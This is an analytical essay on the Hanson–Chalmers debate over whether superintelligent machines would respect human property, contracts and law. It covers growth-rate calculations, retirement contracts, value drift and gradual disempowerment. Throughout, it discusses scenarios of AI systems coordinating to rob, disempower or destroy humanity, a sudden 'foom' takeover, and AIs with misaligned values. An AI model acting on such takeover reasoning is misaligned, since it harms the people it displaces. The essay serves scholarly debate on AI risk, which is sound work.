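Hanson expects machines to succeed people as their descendants, as the mixed families of the Rhine delta succeeded its foragers, but much faster. Chalmers compares the machines to an invading society. The two have argued about this since 2010. Much of the dispute depends on how much neighbouring generations differ in strength, which a simple formula can roughly estimate.

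### Growth without a special cause

In his 2012 paper, Hanson says that past trends are enough to predict superintelligence, without a theory about machines designing machines. The forager population took roughly a million years to grow from ten thousand to ten million, doubling about every 100,000 years. The farming population doubled about every thousand years, and over the last century the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Farming therefore grew about 100 times faster than foraging, and industry nearly 70 times faster than farming. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to eight to twelve weeks.

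Hanson thinks such an era, if it is coming, should start within a century or so, because the economy has already doubled more times under industry than it did under foraging or farming. His figures don't quite show this. They give ten doublings for foraging, about five for farming and about seven for the last century of industry, so the claim depends on how much the economy grew in the two centuries before that. Two past speed-ups are also very little evidence to extrapolate from.

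In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers objects that Hanson ignores the timescale. IQ scores in rich countries have risen by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Three more centuries of it would add 90 points, which might make people more intelligent than anyone now alive, but the gap wouldn't be as large as the one between a person and a mouse. By Hanson's account, civilisation took about 100,000 years to make an advance of that size, and Chalmers says Hanson gives no argument for the "enormous speed-up" needed to repeat it within centuries.

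The complaint is only partly fair. By Hanson's figures, over the last 100,000 years the economy has doubled about once through foraging, five times through farming and seven to twenty times through industry. At today's pace, it would match that total within another two to four centuries. But an economy can double without anyone in it becoming more intelligent, and Chalmers was talking about intelligence. Hanson answers that a whole civilisation's abilities matter more than one isolated mind's for curing diseases and ending poverty.

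### Two old conflicts and a legal remedy

Hanson loosely counts as "descendants" all things, including machines, that originate from people and echo them in form and details. Under this definition, both of Chalmers's main worries are familiar from earlier generations. Chalmers fears that superintelligent systems will compete with people for resources, but overlapping generations have always competed for resources, and the young have sometimes even killed the old. Chalmers also fears that the systems will act on values people reject, but most people's ancestors of a few centuries ago would probably dislike how their descendants live.

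Hanson's remedy is strong legal enforcement of two kinds of contract. In a retirement contract, people save while they are productive in return for a promise of support later. In a bequest contract, they pay younger people or machines to keep some loyalty to them after they die. Compound interest could make these bequests large. At 3 percent a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $370,000 in 200 years. Courts now enforce few such bequest terms because of a distaste for control by "dead hands", so Hanson's remedy depends on changing the law as well as preserving it.

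Hanson expects machines to honour these contracts because abandoning an old and widely used practice could cause other contracts to fail, and a large economy depends on them. He thinks even attempting Chalmers's ideal, a proof of benign values at every step, would require very strict controls. He argues that contracts would be easier and safer, though he concedes they won't work in every scenario.

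Hanson allows that machines could make a difference. Faster growth or longer lives could put more generations in the world at once and widen the gap between the strongest and the weakest. Copying minds directly, or writing values into them explicitly, could make it easier to pass values on. He wanted Chalmers to explain differences like these instead of presenting the whole conflict as new.

### What people could offer, and why machines would obey

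In his reply, Chalmers did name a difference, which is the size of the power gap between people and AI systems. Because of that gap, people might have too little to offer to make a bargain worth keeping, and AI systems might have little incentive to respect the existing human legal system.

Suppose the retired baker promises a machine her savings if it keeps her shop a bakery after she dies. If the machine can take the savings anyway, the promise gives it no reason to comply. A bequest can buy loyalty only if something already protects the money, so the remedy depends much more on respect for law than on the size of the payment.

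Chalmers adds that both problems depend on the machines' values. If those values were close enough to human ones, people might have something to offer the machines, and the machines might care about legal stability. Even that isn't certain, since invading human societies have often disregarded the law and property of the people already there. If the machines' values were very different, we could learn little about their behavior from how people treat contracts. Chalmers concludes that even someone who adopts Hanson's remedy has to get the machines' values into an acceptable range first.

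### Speeding up the clock

Hanson replied in *When Is "Soon"?* that Chalmers was relying on a scenario he hadn't acknowledged. The scenario resembles one Yudkowsky had defended in debates with Hanson, in which a harmless-looking machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. Hanson granted that familiar ways of managing conflict would be inadequate against such a machine. But Chalmers had claimed to be discussing any great growth in intelligence within centuries.

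Hanson instead imagines people's descendants gradually becoming more capable and living faster lives, with shorter gaps between generations, until as much changes in 300 years as in the previous 100,000. Generations far apart have always differed enormously in power, and people have never had much incentive to respect the wishes of remote ancestors. Hanson thinks conflict stayed manageable mainly because neighbouring generations had roughly comparable power, and much less because they shared values. He asks why our descendants couldn't manage their conflicts in the same way, only with events closer together, if neighbouring generations still have comparable power.

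One possible answer is that many more generations would be alive at once. To test it, Hanson imagines a world where the industrial revolution never sped up growth, so the economy still doubles only every thousand years. A tiny fraction of each generation have their brains preserved in plastic at room temperature and are revived at some point in the next thousand generations. Hanson doubts that this would suddenly make it crucial for today's generation to stop all later generations from having the wrong values.

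He is probably right about the civilisation as a whole. With thirty years between generations, each one is only about 2 percent more capable than the last, and a few visitors from the past wouldn't much disturb relations between neighbouring generations. But a woman who sleeps through all thousand generations wakes 30,000 years later. Capability has doubled thirty times by then, so the society she wakes to is about a billion times as capable as the one she left.

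She would also have to survive the wait. If each generation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of throwing out the stored brains, hers would have only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand generations. If it did last, she would then depend entirely on her hosts, so she would have good reason to care about their values. People who lived through an intelligence explosion without speeding up themselves would be in much the same position, except that they would be awake throughout.

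Hanson argues that "soon" means little unless it is compared with something else. He might not mind a cancer that progressed ten times faster than he expected if the search for a cure and other processes went a hundred times faster. By the same reasoning, faster machines matter more to people if human lives and decisions stay slow, which Hanson largely concedes in his 2012 comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter.

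### The gap in numbers

If capacity doubles every *T* years and a new generation arrives every *g* years, each generation has 2^(*g*/*T*) times the capacity of the one before it. The table applies this formula to Hanson's growth eras, an imagined fast future and a single jump. Its last column shows the gap after ten years for someone whose capacity doesn't change.

| Case | Doubling time (*T*) | Time between generations (*g*) | Gap between neighbours | Gap after ten years of standing still |
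|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 100,000 years | 30 years | 1.0002 times | 1.00007 times |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 30 years | 1.02 times | 1.007 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 30 years | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Fast future | 3 months | 6 months | 4 times | About 1.1 trillion times |
| One jump, then industry's pace | 15 years after the jump | 30 years | 1,000 times at the jump, then 4 times | About 1,600 times |

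The gap between neighbouring generations in the fast future supports Hanson. Generations arrive sixty times as often as they do now, but the economy also doubles sixty times as fast, so it still grows by a factor of 4 from one generation to the next. Industrialization had already raised that factor from 1.02 to 4 without destroying the security of the old, and state pensions appeared only after the change.

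The last column supports Chalmers. Forty doublings fit into ten years, so someone who retires at 65 as the fast growth begins is about a thousandfold behind after two and a half years and about a trillionfold behind at 75. That gap remains even if each later successor is comparable in power to the one before it.

She could keep up if she too thought and lived sixty times faster. Chalmers would prefer that people become superintelligent themselves, which he says would probably mean giving up their biological core entirely. Hanson reads this as a wish that one's own generation should always be the most capable one around. His description is fair, but it leaves the problem unsolved for anyone who can't or won't make the change.

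The single jump of 1,000 partly supports both Chalmers and Hanson. It breaks one link, as Chalmers fears, but every later gap is 4 again, so Hanson's account could still hold among the machines. If the jump falls between people and the first advanced machines, the only broken link is the one between people and their machine successors.

But total output is only a rough proxy for power. It can grow because there are more people or because they make more clothes, neither of which does much to help one generation overpower another. It also exaggerates the gap in power between people who share an economy. A 70-year-old and a 40-year-old use the same hospitals and phones, can own shares in the same companies, and each have one vote. In the fast future, a person who kept a billionth of the economy would have about a thousand times the total output of the world she retired from. Output can also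 understate power. A machine that earned little but could break into any computer would be much more dangerous than other machines with the same income.

The three-month doubling time is an assumption. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, an economics website, the economist Bryan Caplan called Hanson's predictions of such growth his "single craziest claim". He argued that an economy that doubled every month would have to overcome bottlenecks faster and faster, and that something as ordinary as zoning could stop it. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry. If Caplan is right, the trillionfold gap never opens, but a jump at one link could still occur.

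### Would the contracts last?

Suppose the baker retires at the start of the fast future with a contract that guarantees her support. Ten years later, twenty new generations of machines have arrived, and the twentieth runs much of the economy. For her contract to survive, each generation with the power to cancel it must leave it in place, even if that generation doesn't enforce it. If each has a 99 percent chance of doing so, the contract has about an 82 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 55 percent chance of lasting thirty.

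Caplan made a similar calculation about *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book on a future economy of "ems", human minds copied into software. Ems would live so fast that they experienced thousands of years in one human year. Caplan calculates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of taking people's property, the chance over a human year, or about a hundred generations of ems, would be around 40 percent.

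Hanson replied that Caplan was reading too much reassurance into his book. He had called it "a reasonable hope" that people would become the retirees of the new world, and he could say little about what might happen after the age of em, which would last a year or two. Caplan asked again whether his calculation was wrong.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every generation is equally likely to break the contract, whatever earlier generations did. If contract law becomes more entrenched each time a generation honours it, the risk should fall. Suppose the first generation has a 0.5 percent chance of breaking the contract, and each later one has nine tenths of the risk of the one before. The total risk then never exceeds 5 percent, however many generations there are. Hanson's hope of entrenching the practice early therefore matters a great deal. But the risk could also rise over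 the generations, because machines might have less reason to keep the law as people fell further behind.

Machines that expect stronger successors would have the same reason as human workers to support pensions, and fast growth would make that reason more urgent. A 25-year-old worker has forty years before she needs a pension, but in the fast future, a new machine's successor is four times as capable within six months, and the most capable machines are a thousand times as capable within two and a half years. Courts that refused to honour old contracts would therefore soon threaten that machine as well as humans.

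That motive requires old machines to stay around with interests of their own. If a company deletes each generation when the next arrives, or if every machine can upgrade itself and never falls behind, there are no retired machines to defend the pension system. People would then be the only retirees, and the chain of neighbours that was supposed to protect them wouldn't exist. Enforcement could also be too slow. A year-long lawsuit would begin in front of one generation of machines and end two generations later.

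### The same law among machines

Hanson thinks it is very important that machines settle disputes with people under the same law they use among themselves. In an earlier post, *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares the future to a foreign country where one has to retire. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she cares less about her neighbours' opinions than about whether they respect her property. If machines rely on the same property law among themselves, robbing people would weaken a law the machines need.

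Hanson had already concluded by 2010 that people should make the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent, and that both groups should use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace. He repeats both conclusions in *Chalmers Reply #2*.

The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack in a smaller conflict. Someone who wants to break that promise has to persuade a majority, measured by power, to break it at the same time. Each person he approaches may report him, and may be punished for keeping quiet. Even if the majority succeeds, its members have shown that a majority can rob a minority, and they could be in the minority next time.

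Neither of these mechanisms depends on kindness, so both could work among machines. They could also protect the weak, even someone a trillionfold behind, as long as there are many powerful agents and none can easily organise the rest. That makes them a better answer to Chalmers than the point about neighbours. However, the essay admits that compassion and conformity may also explain why people rarely rob the powerless, and that machines might have less of either. And if three agents held as much power as everyone else combined, they could organise a takeover far more easily than millions could.

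The essay argues that the greatest danger is an obvious line between people and machines. If everyone can see that line, machines considering robbing people can expect other machines to join in without being asked. They can also tell themselves that the robbery will stop at the line, which makes them less afraid of being robbed next. Separate laws for people and machines would make this worse. A wide variety of machines, including mixtures of people and machines, would make the line harder to see.

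Shared laws could also hurt people even if everyone obeyed them. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* pointed out that high inflation could wipe out human savings and leave people with only what they could earn by working. The same reader imagined 100 trillion AI entities voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it causes fires and corrodes metal. The AIs might pay for the oxygen of everyone already alive and charge only those born later. They would outvote ten billion people, and every contract could remain in force. Hanson's remedy therefore needs limits on what a majority may do as well as contract law, and machines would have to accept those limits too.

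Machines may not need human law among themselves. According to the notice for *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture on law and ethics, rules are valuable to people because people process limited information, show bias and favouritism, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. Two machines that could inspect each other's code, for example, might trust each other without a judge. They could then let the courts decay with little loss to themselves, and the fear of unravelling would no longer protect people.

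Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game-theoretic models to argue that current law traps people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by trying to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They would give AI systems a stake in human law by granting them the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can, because a system with property has something to lose in a war. This supports Hanson's idea of common institutions, although Salib and Goldstein start from what happens if machines have no rights among people, rather than from Hanson's question of how people can keep their rights among machines.

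### Would machines form one bloc?

Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024) examines Hanson's charge that people who fear AI are treating machines as a hostile out-group. Carlsmith, a philosopher, takes the charge seriously but doubts that legal and social incentives would still protect people if AI systems held most of the hard power. Law protects the weak only if the strong don't all combine against them. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI systems will have values like ours from the claim that companies will train them to fit into the economy.

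In a comment under the essay, Matthew Barnett says that it misses part of Hanson's argument. He argues that AI systems won't necessarily form a unified coalition against people, any more than clever people form one against everybody else. Clever people could perhaps win such a fight, but they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side.

Barnett concludes that it is a mistake to treat many AI systems, or even many copies of one model, as a single agent. Barnett also concludes that machines, like people, would find it hard to plan a violent takeover because every new recruit might expose the plot, and that a system trained to catch other systems in deception would have no particular reason to join them just because they are also AI.

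The point about exposure is strong if the machines decide independently. If each machine approached has a 1 percent chance of reporting the plan, at least one of 500 recruits will almost certainly report it. But if the recruits are 500 copies of one model that all respond in the same way, the total risk is only about 1 percent. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, goes further and argues that evolutionary pressure could favour groups of related software minds whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger for systems with different designs and owners than for copies.

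Another commenter, Nick K., answered that Barnett was assuming many robustly aligned AI systems, which would make a takeover less likely. Without them, Nick K. didn't think a unified coalition was inevitable, but thought the other outcomes might look the same to people. The objection about alignment is right for the system that guards against deception, since Barnett relies on its training having worked. It is less convincing for the exposure of plots, because a misaligned machine might report a rival's plot for selfish reasons.

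Still, machines could leave people out without a secret conspiracy. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, one participant points out that the European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. The participant imagines a Native American prophet who advises his people to sign treaties and rely on the law and balance of power that keep the Europeans from destroying one another, and says he would have been "disastrously wrong". Yudkowsky, quoted in the same discussion, similarly expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

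A sceptic in the discussion replied that AI systems start out inside human society, whereas the people who conquered horses were not built by horses and did not each begin life serving a particular horse. In response, the first participant imagined an island called Atlantis, with ancient Greek levels of technology and cliffs that no army could climb. In 1500, it begins to import European slaves, servants and craftsmen. Its laws forbid Atlanteans to learn European languages or understand European ideas, just as people might be unable to understand what advanced machines know. By 1800, Europeans outnumber Atlanteans a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. The participant expects the Atlanteans to have lost their rights or their lives well before then, even though the change was gradual and they chose it.

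The island is invented, so it can't show what would happen. The story also assumes that everyone still knows who is European. But it counters the idea that people are safe because machines begin as their servants. The colonial record is stronger evidence, since it shows that powers can be bitter rivals and still victimize the same people. They need only a distinction between themselves and the people they exclude to do this, not equal strength or common values.

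Barnett's argument does expose a weakness in some stories about AI takeover. *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"*, a reply to the writer Holden Karnofsky, notes that he takes it as a premise that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. Whether they would do so probably depends on how they arise. If many different machines each had trading partners and allies among both people and other machines, there would be no obvious division between humans and AIs. A single jump in capability followed by thousands of copies of the same model would create that division from the start.

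## Changing human values without AI

Hanson expects conflict between generations to get worse even without AI, because human values will keep changing, and at a faster rate. The claim that AI at most hastens people's loss of control over the future rests mainly on this forecast, since it assumes they would eventually lose control to their human descendants anyway.

### More change in every lifetime

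Hanson set out the argument in his 2012 comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. He says that humanity's total capacity has grown at an accelerating rate over the very long run. Values, as shown in both deeds and words, have also changed, and they changed faster when capacity grew faster. Many of the early changes were genetic, while most recent ones are cultural. Because people live at least as long as they used to, they now see more change in both capacity and values during their lives. So older people overlap with younger ones who are more powerful and whose values they dislike, and both gaps widen as change speeds up.

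Hanson argues that this danger doesn't depend on machines by rewording a warning about them. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned of machines so much better than people at manufacturing, science, persuasion and strategy that people would have nothing to offer them in a negotiation. Such machines might destroy people and what they value as a side effect. Hanson replaces the machines with "descendants", and the warning still makes sense. He concludes that it hardly matters whether our descendants are machines or "biological meat", or whether their advantage comes from intelligence or raw physical power.

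The edited warning is in one respect less plausible for human descendants, because they would get most of their added capability from tools and institutions they share with older people. Fast change without AI would therefore widen the gap in values much more than the gap in power. The gap in power matters more for older people's safety, since they could hate what their country had become and still collect their pensions.

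### "Unaligned" grandchildren

In April 2023, when ChatGPT had given many people their first vivid look at advanced AI, Hanson restated the argument in the language of AI safety, where an "aligned" system is one that wants what people want it to want. He made three assumptions:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change.
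3. Those rates of technological and economic change will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

He argued that our descendants will therefore soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour, and so be unaligned with us even without AI. If this happens soon enough, people alive today will live alongside them and be the weaker side in the conflict.

At fifty times today's rate, an adult life of 50 years would contain 2,500 years' worth of change, slightly more than the time since Aristotle. That assumes the changes add up. If they went in random directions, fifty times as many changes would move a society only about seven times as far.

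The forecast of fiftyfold growth, which Caplan found very hard to believe, is difficult to fit into a future without AI. Hanson describes such an economy in detail in *The Age of Em*, where software copies of human minds, or "ems", do the work. An economy that doubles every few months needs workers who can multiply about that quickly, and children take twenty years to grow up. Without AI or ems, the growth would need another cause. Values could change faster without faster economic growth, but then Hanson's second assumption would no longer support the prediction.

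Human lifespans also limit how fast a society's values can change, because opinions shift mainly as younger people replace older ones. Replacing half of all adults takes about thirty years. Hanson describes a world where culture changes as much in a decade as it would in a thousand years at current rates. An electorate of ordinary people couldn't change that much in a decade unless adults became much more willing to change their minds.

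Human values might change even without AI, since people adapt when their circumstances change. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), Hanson says that people eagerly change their values about work, family, death and international relations. If older people change their minds along with everyone else, generations conflict less, and older people would lose more of their original values but mind it less.

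### How a sudden takeover differs

Hanson compared this future with the AI scenario that most worried his readers, a sudden takeover that people in the field call "foom". In that scenario, an AI like the basement machine he and Yudkowsky had debated takes control, and its values also change along the way. He thought the two futures were surprisingly similar, but granted three differences.

One difference from ordinary generational change is that AI descendants would come from "metal and math" instead of biology, sex and parenting. Hanson asks whether this can matter so much. It probably can, because the old would lose the influence and affection that come with raising their successors, whatever those successors are made of.

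Another difference is speed, since foom is much faster than any growth Hanson expects. The forum post *“What Are Reasonable AI Fears?” by Robin Hanson* reproduces a passage in which he puts its probability at much less than one percent. The scenario needs an advance that comes in one large lump, improves abilities of nearly every kind and stays secret within one project, and each of these is rare. It also needs owners who fail to notice that the values of a very profitable product have changed radically. A reader objected that the values don't need to change, because the AI could be misaligned before it gains any power. The objection is right, and it makes the scenario somewhat more likely than Hanson's list suggests.

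The remaining difference is that a single AI is less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of people it has made obsolete. In Hanson's own scenario, older minds might hope to retire to the margins of society and live off their investments, but he calls such hopes "far from assured" if a decade brings a thousand years of cultural change. His comparison therefore gives more reason to worry about human descendants but little reason to think machines are safe.

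Hanson thinks most people have always feared change and would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming. He says that fifty years ago the public thought it could see a nuclear-powered future unusually clearly, and in effect voted against it. He worries that the world will now stop AI, then the next big change, until progress "grinds to a halt". Yet in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) he writes that people may have benefited from change so far only by luck. He allows that stopping change, or creating central powers that permit only widely approved changes, may be worth considering, but he doesn't think AI is the fundamental problem.

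### Counting by change instead of years

Many people care less about strangers who will live further in the future, and economists call the rate at which this concern falls a discount rate. Hanson had earlier told Chalmers that "soon" means little on its own, and he thinks an altruist's discount rate should follow the amount of change. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) likewise sees no clear reason to care about clock time rather than the rate at which the creatures involved experience events.

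Suppose a man cares 10 percent less about future people for each time the economy doubles before they live. If it doubles every 15 years, people 75 years from now are five doublings away, and he cares about them 59 percent as much as people alive today. If it doubles fifty times as fast, five doublings take 18 months, so he cares that much about people 18 months from now. Because he measures distance in doublings, faster change doesn't bring strange descendants any closer to him.

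Some people do lose from faster drift in values, as Hanson admits. Imagine a woman who discounts the future by the year, so she cares a good deal about the next century but hardly at all about the ten thousand years after it. If values drift slowly, most of the change will come after the period she cares about. Faster drift would move it into that period. For someone who cares equally about all future people, the same drift eventually happens either way.

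Hanson's rule is about altruism, but much of what people fear from rapid change is personal. A 60-year-old who worries about her eighties is worried for herself. If change came fifty times faster than it does today, she would live through 1,250 years' worth of it by her 85th birthday. Counting time by events doesn't ease her worry, because she still lives and ages in calendar years.

### How far human values could go

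Even if human values drift quickly, they may not be able to drift very far, because people in every generation feel hunger and pain and depend on others' care as children. One participant in the debate over Garfinkel's argument felt that the values of humans 150,000 years ago were not so different from ours on an absolute scale.

Hanson replies that culture already lets humans express a very wide range of values, and he sees no obvious limits to that range. Genetic engineering could widen it, and ems might widen it further by altering their own brains. He also thinks people and AI systems differ much less in how pliable they are than others believe. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which the AI researcher Katja Grace told Hanson that it would be bad if most of the far future went to value systems that produce nothing she thinks good. Hanson answered that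 human values have already changed a great deal over history and that we should expect them to change more.

Nobody has measured how far culture can change people's values, so Hanson may be right that the limits are wide. But there must be some limits, because a culture that taught everyone to starve their infants would die out within a generation. A company, by contrast, could keep copying a machine that was indifferent to infants for as long as customers paid for it.

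Machines could hold a wider range of values than humans. A commenter on the 2012 text joked that human generations disagree about relatively trivial things, like which god to believe in and which enemies they may kill. A machine might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. Hanson accepts that AI could in principle hold any values, but he expects that in practice, at least in the shorter run, AI systems will take over roles that people used to fill, or similar ones, and will have values to match. Carlsmith considers this inference from roles to values too quick.

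The same commenter pointed out that later generations have rarely had both the power and the desire to exterminate earlier ones, and that people would be much keener to control their descendants' values if they had. Hanson answers in Quillette that today's working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their property. He thinks they hold back mainly because they fear punishment, disapproval and being robbed in turn, and less out of affection or morality. In 2023 he also argued that anyone who thinks AI systems are far less aligned than people must believe that human descendants would be far less likely than AI systems to kill their elders, even if culture changed much faster. He asked how sure they are of that.

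A reasonable person could be fairly sure that a younger generation would not destroy its elders. People have often killed strangers and neighbours in great numbers, but they have rarely set out to destroy the generation that raised them. This was true even in centuries when law was weak, so deterrence can't explain all of their restraint. But Hanson is right that this restraint has never been tested by a thousand years' worth of cultural change in a single decade.

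### An argument that may prove too much

In 2025 Hanson used the comparison to argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In his paraphrase, the book argues that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in new conditions. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that natural selection would produce a liking for ice cream, or for sex with contraception. It concludes that nobody can predict what today's AI systems will want once they are powerful, and that most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us.

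Hanson objects that this argument implies that any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones, would also want unpredictable things and kill anyone weaker. He therefore doubts some of its premises, including that past training allows no predictions at all and that people must exert all their influence early or lose it. There might instead be a long period in which people react to what AI systems do and reward the behaviour they like. If so, the first-step claim is false on either reading, because people would still be intervening and shaping values many machines later.

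A commenter under *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* answered the argument with an analogy to car engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a good engine, but that doesn't mean every change to an engine ruins it. A competent engineer who wants the engine to run may change it without doing harm, while random changes to the blueprint will certainly do harm. On this view, good things survive when someone who values them takes care to pass them on. This is a fair answer for machines, but it also counts against letting human culture drift, which is close to what Hanson said the argument implied.

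In a comment on a forum copy of Hanson's post, Falk Lieder argued that the tastes in question were predictable. Animals evolve rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, so it makes sense that similar new things set them off. He thought engineers might foresee many of an AI's mistakes in the same way. Erich Grunewald replied that this reasoning works for ice cream but not for poetry, chess or monasteries. His examples suggest that selection can produce wants that nobody could foresee, but also that such wants can be harmless, at least in human poets and monks, who were never far more powerful than everyone else.

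Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* applies the same worry to relations between people. One argument for fearing slightly wrong machine values is that two ideas of what is good can agree in ordinary life but diverge completely when someone pursues either to the limit. This argument isn't specific to machines. Two people who want to fill the universe with pleasure but define pleasure slightly differently might each find the other's universe worthless, and two complete egoists certainly would. If small differences in values are this dangerous, hardly anyone could trust anyone else with unlimited power, or even trust themselves with it after a book had changed their mind.

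Carlsmith doesn't hold that view, and thinks a great many humans would do far better with such power than a machine that maximizes paperclips. He concludes that the problem is partly the balance of power, not only values. People have never shared a single set of values, and they have lived together partly because nobody could impose one. A commenter argues that if adding powerful beings with different values always made one worse off, population growth would be a threat, yet few people would feel safer on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion.

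Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from this, since AI may upset the balance of power, and even a world of many rival AIs could contain nothing good for people. There is more reason for comfort in a future without AI, because human values can drift until they would seem strange to earlier generations without any one person gaining the power to reshape the world.

### Fixing values first

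Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted descendants with "a transparent design with a clearly definable utility function", where the utility function is a precise statement of the machine's goals. They also wanted the world to slow its progress towards more capable machines until someone had worked out how to make such goals stable and desirable.

Hanson calls this "value totalitarianism". A political totalitarian controls institutions in detail to prevent unwanted political change, and will give up economic growth to do so. A value totalitarian controls everything that affects values, and will give up growth in capacity until that control is complete. Hanson doubts that this can be done. It seems to require AI, since nobody can write a utility function into a child, and some of the early, efficient AI designs would have to be transparent. Then either all the teams would have to agree to use good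 values, or the first to succeed would have to use them and stop everyone else. Hanson is wary of the power this would take, and compares it to brainwashing children until they can no longer question what they have learned. Still, he concedes that value totalitarianism "deserves to be among the range of responses" to future conflicts between generations.

The condition about transparent designs has not been met so far, because the leading AI systems are trained on data and nobody can read their goals. The worry about concentrated power is as strong as it was in 2012. The charge of brainwashing is weaker. The person who reposted Hanson's comment doubted that Muehlhauser and Salamon would recognise themselves in it, and argued that designers can't avoid a choice. If one method produces friendly machines and another produces unfriendly ones, a designer who picks either could be accused of brainwashing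 machines into friendliness or hostility.

Carlsmith makes a similar point by imagining a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. A bystander diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. The bystander has done nothing to Sally's mind, because Sally never exists. Carlsmith adds that present AI training instead reshapes a system that already exists, so the worry about brainwashing is more serious.

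His main reply to Hanson is that the forecast of drift supports the opposite policy. If human values without AI really would drift until the resulting world was worthless by our standards, even after careful thought, then anyone who cares whether the future is good has a reason to control it more. People can do this without freezing today's opinions, as long as they leave room for changes they would accept on reflection.

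Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match their own. Carlsmith answers that almost any creature is glad of whatever produced its values. If we carelessly filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Hanson makes a similar point in The Jim Rutt Show interview. He says that changes in values usually come at the end of a fight between factions, and that the winners then tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the result. He asks how far anyone can trust those stories.

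According to Carlsmith, a better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad of the change once they understood the reasons for it. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have come to agree that nobody is by nature another person's property if someone had explained why. In that case, preventing later people from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards, and his example would be a good reason to leave our descendants free.

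But Hanson holds that competition, chance and economic growth caused most of the change in values, and that reasoning had little to do with it. If so, Aristotle might hear the change fully explained and still be horrified. Leaving the future alone would then have been a disaster by his standards, and people who copy the Greeks' restraint should expect a future that would horrify them too, however well they understood it. Hanson can't easily use the Greeks both as proof that values drift without reasoning and as a model of how to treat one's descendants.

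Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how shocked the Greeks would be. They would probably come to accept some changes and not others. Aristotle might come to oppose slavery but never accept how little most people now care about their city. A generation in his position would want to stop some changes and allow others, but would not know in advance which it would approve of after more thought. This uncertainty is a reason both to keep the power to reverse changes and to be slow to use it. Carlsmith says that trying to control future people's values still makes him uncomfortable. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder reaches a similar position by studying how cultures change, and warns against locking in values too early.

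### Whether correction speeds up too

Hanson has since come to regard human drift as a danger in its own right. As *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises it, the world once had many cultures, and famine and war eliminated those whose customs worked badly. Over the last couple of centuries, the number of cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war put less pressure on those that remain. Cultures keep changing, but with much less selection for customs that work. Hanson sees falling birth rates as a sign of this. On this account, the drift is most obviously a problem for the culture itself, which will probably die out if it stops being adaptive.

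A participant in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that human values would keep drifting even if engineers solved AI alignment, and that AI would speed up the drift. The participant also reports that Hanson accepts some drift because he fears what preventing it would require. A civilisation determined to prevent it might have to avoid settling other stars for a billion years.

Speeding up the drift can still do harm. Suppose a society takes thirty years to notice that a new custom is harmful and undo it. If the drift were fifty times faster, the society would undergo as much further change in those thirty years as it would in 1,500 years at today's pace. If it could also notice and undo harmful customs fifty times as fast, it would need about seven months and be no worse off than before.

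People could speed up some of this work, such as gathering statistics or passing laws. But they can't quickly find out how a new custom affects children, because children take twenty years to grow up. In a future without AI, that delay also slows the change itself, since the next generation can't take over until it has grown up. AI could speed up the succession without shortening the time needed to learn its effects on children. A company could replace its models several times before a child born on the day of the first release learned to read, and her parents would still need years to find out how the first model had affected her.

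## An economy that no longer needs human work

People could also lose their influence gradually, without any machine designing its successor or far surpassing earlier ones. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes a future in which AI systems take over human work task by task, and each change makes sense to whoever makes it. In this scenario, nobody seizes power and no single advance matters much, but after enough of these changes, governments, markets and culture stop serving people.

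Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people now for two reasons. People control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also can't run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative even when nobody votes on it. AI removes the second reason. It also weakens explicit control, because people without wages have less to spend and a government that doesn't need its voters has less to fear from them.

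Competition could push people into such an economy even if nearly everyone dislikes it. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a hospital would look reckless if it let a human operate once machines were better surgeons. Economists often answer that people will always find some work, because even a machine that is better at everything should concentrate on what it does best. Duvenaud accepts the principle, but thinks dealing with people could cost an employer more than their work is worth. Similarly, few firms would want to hire a 12-year-old for a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it.

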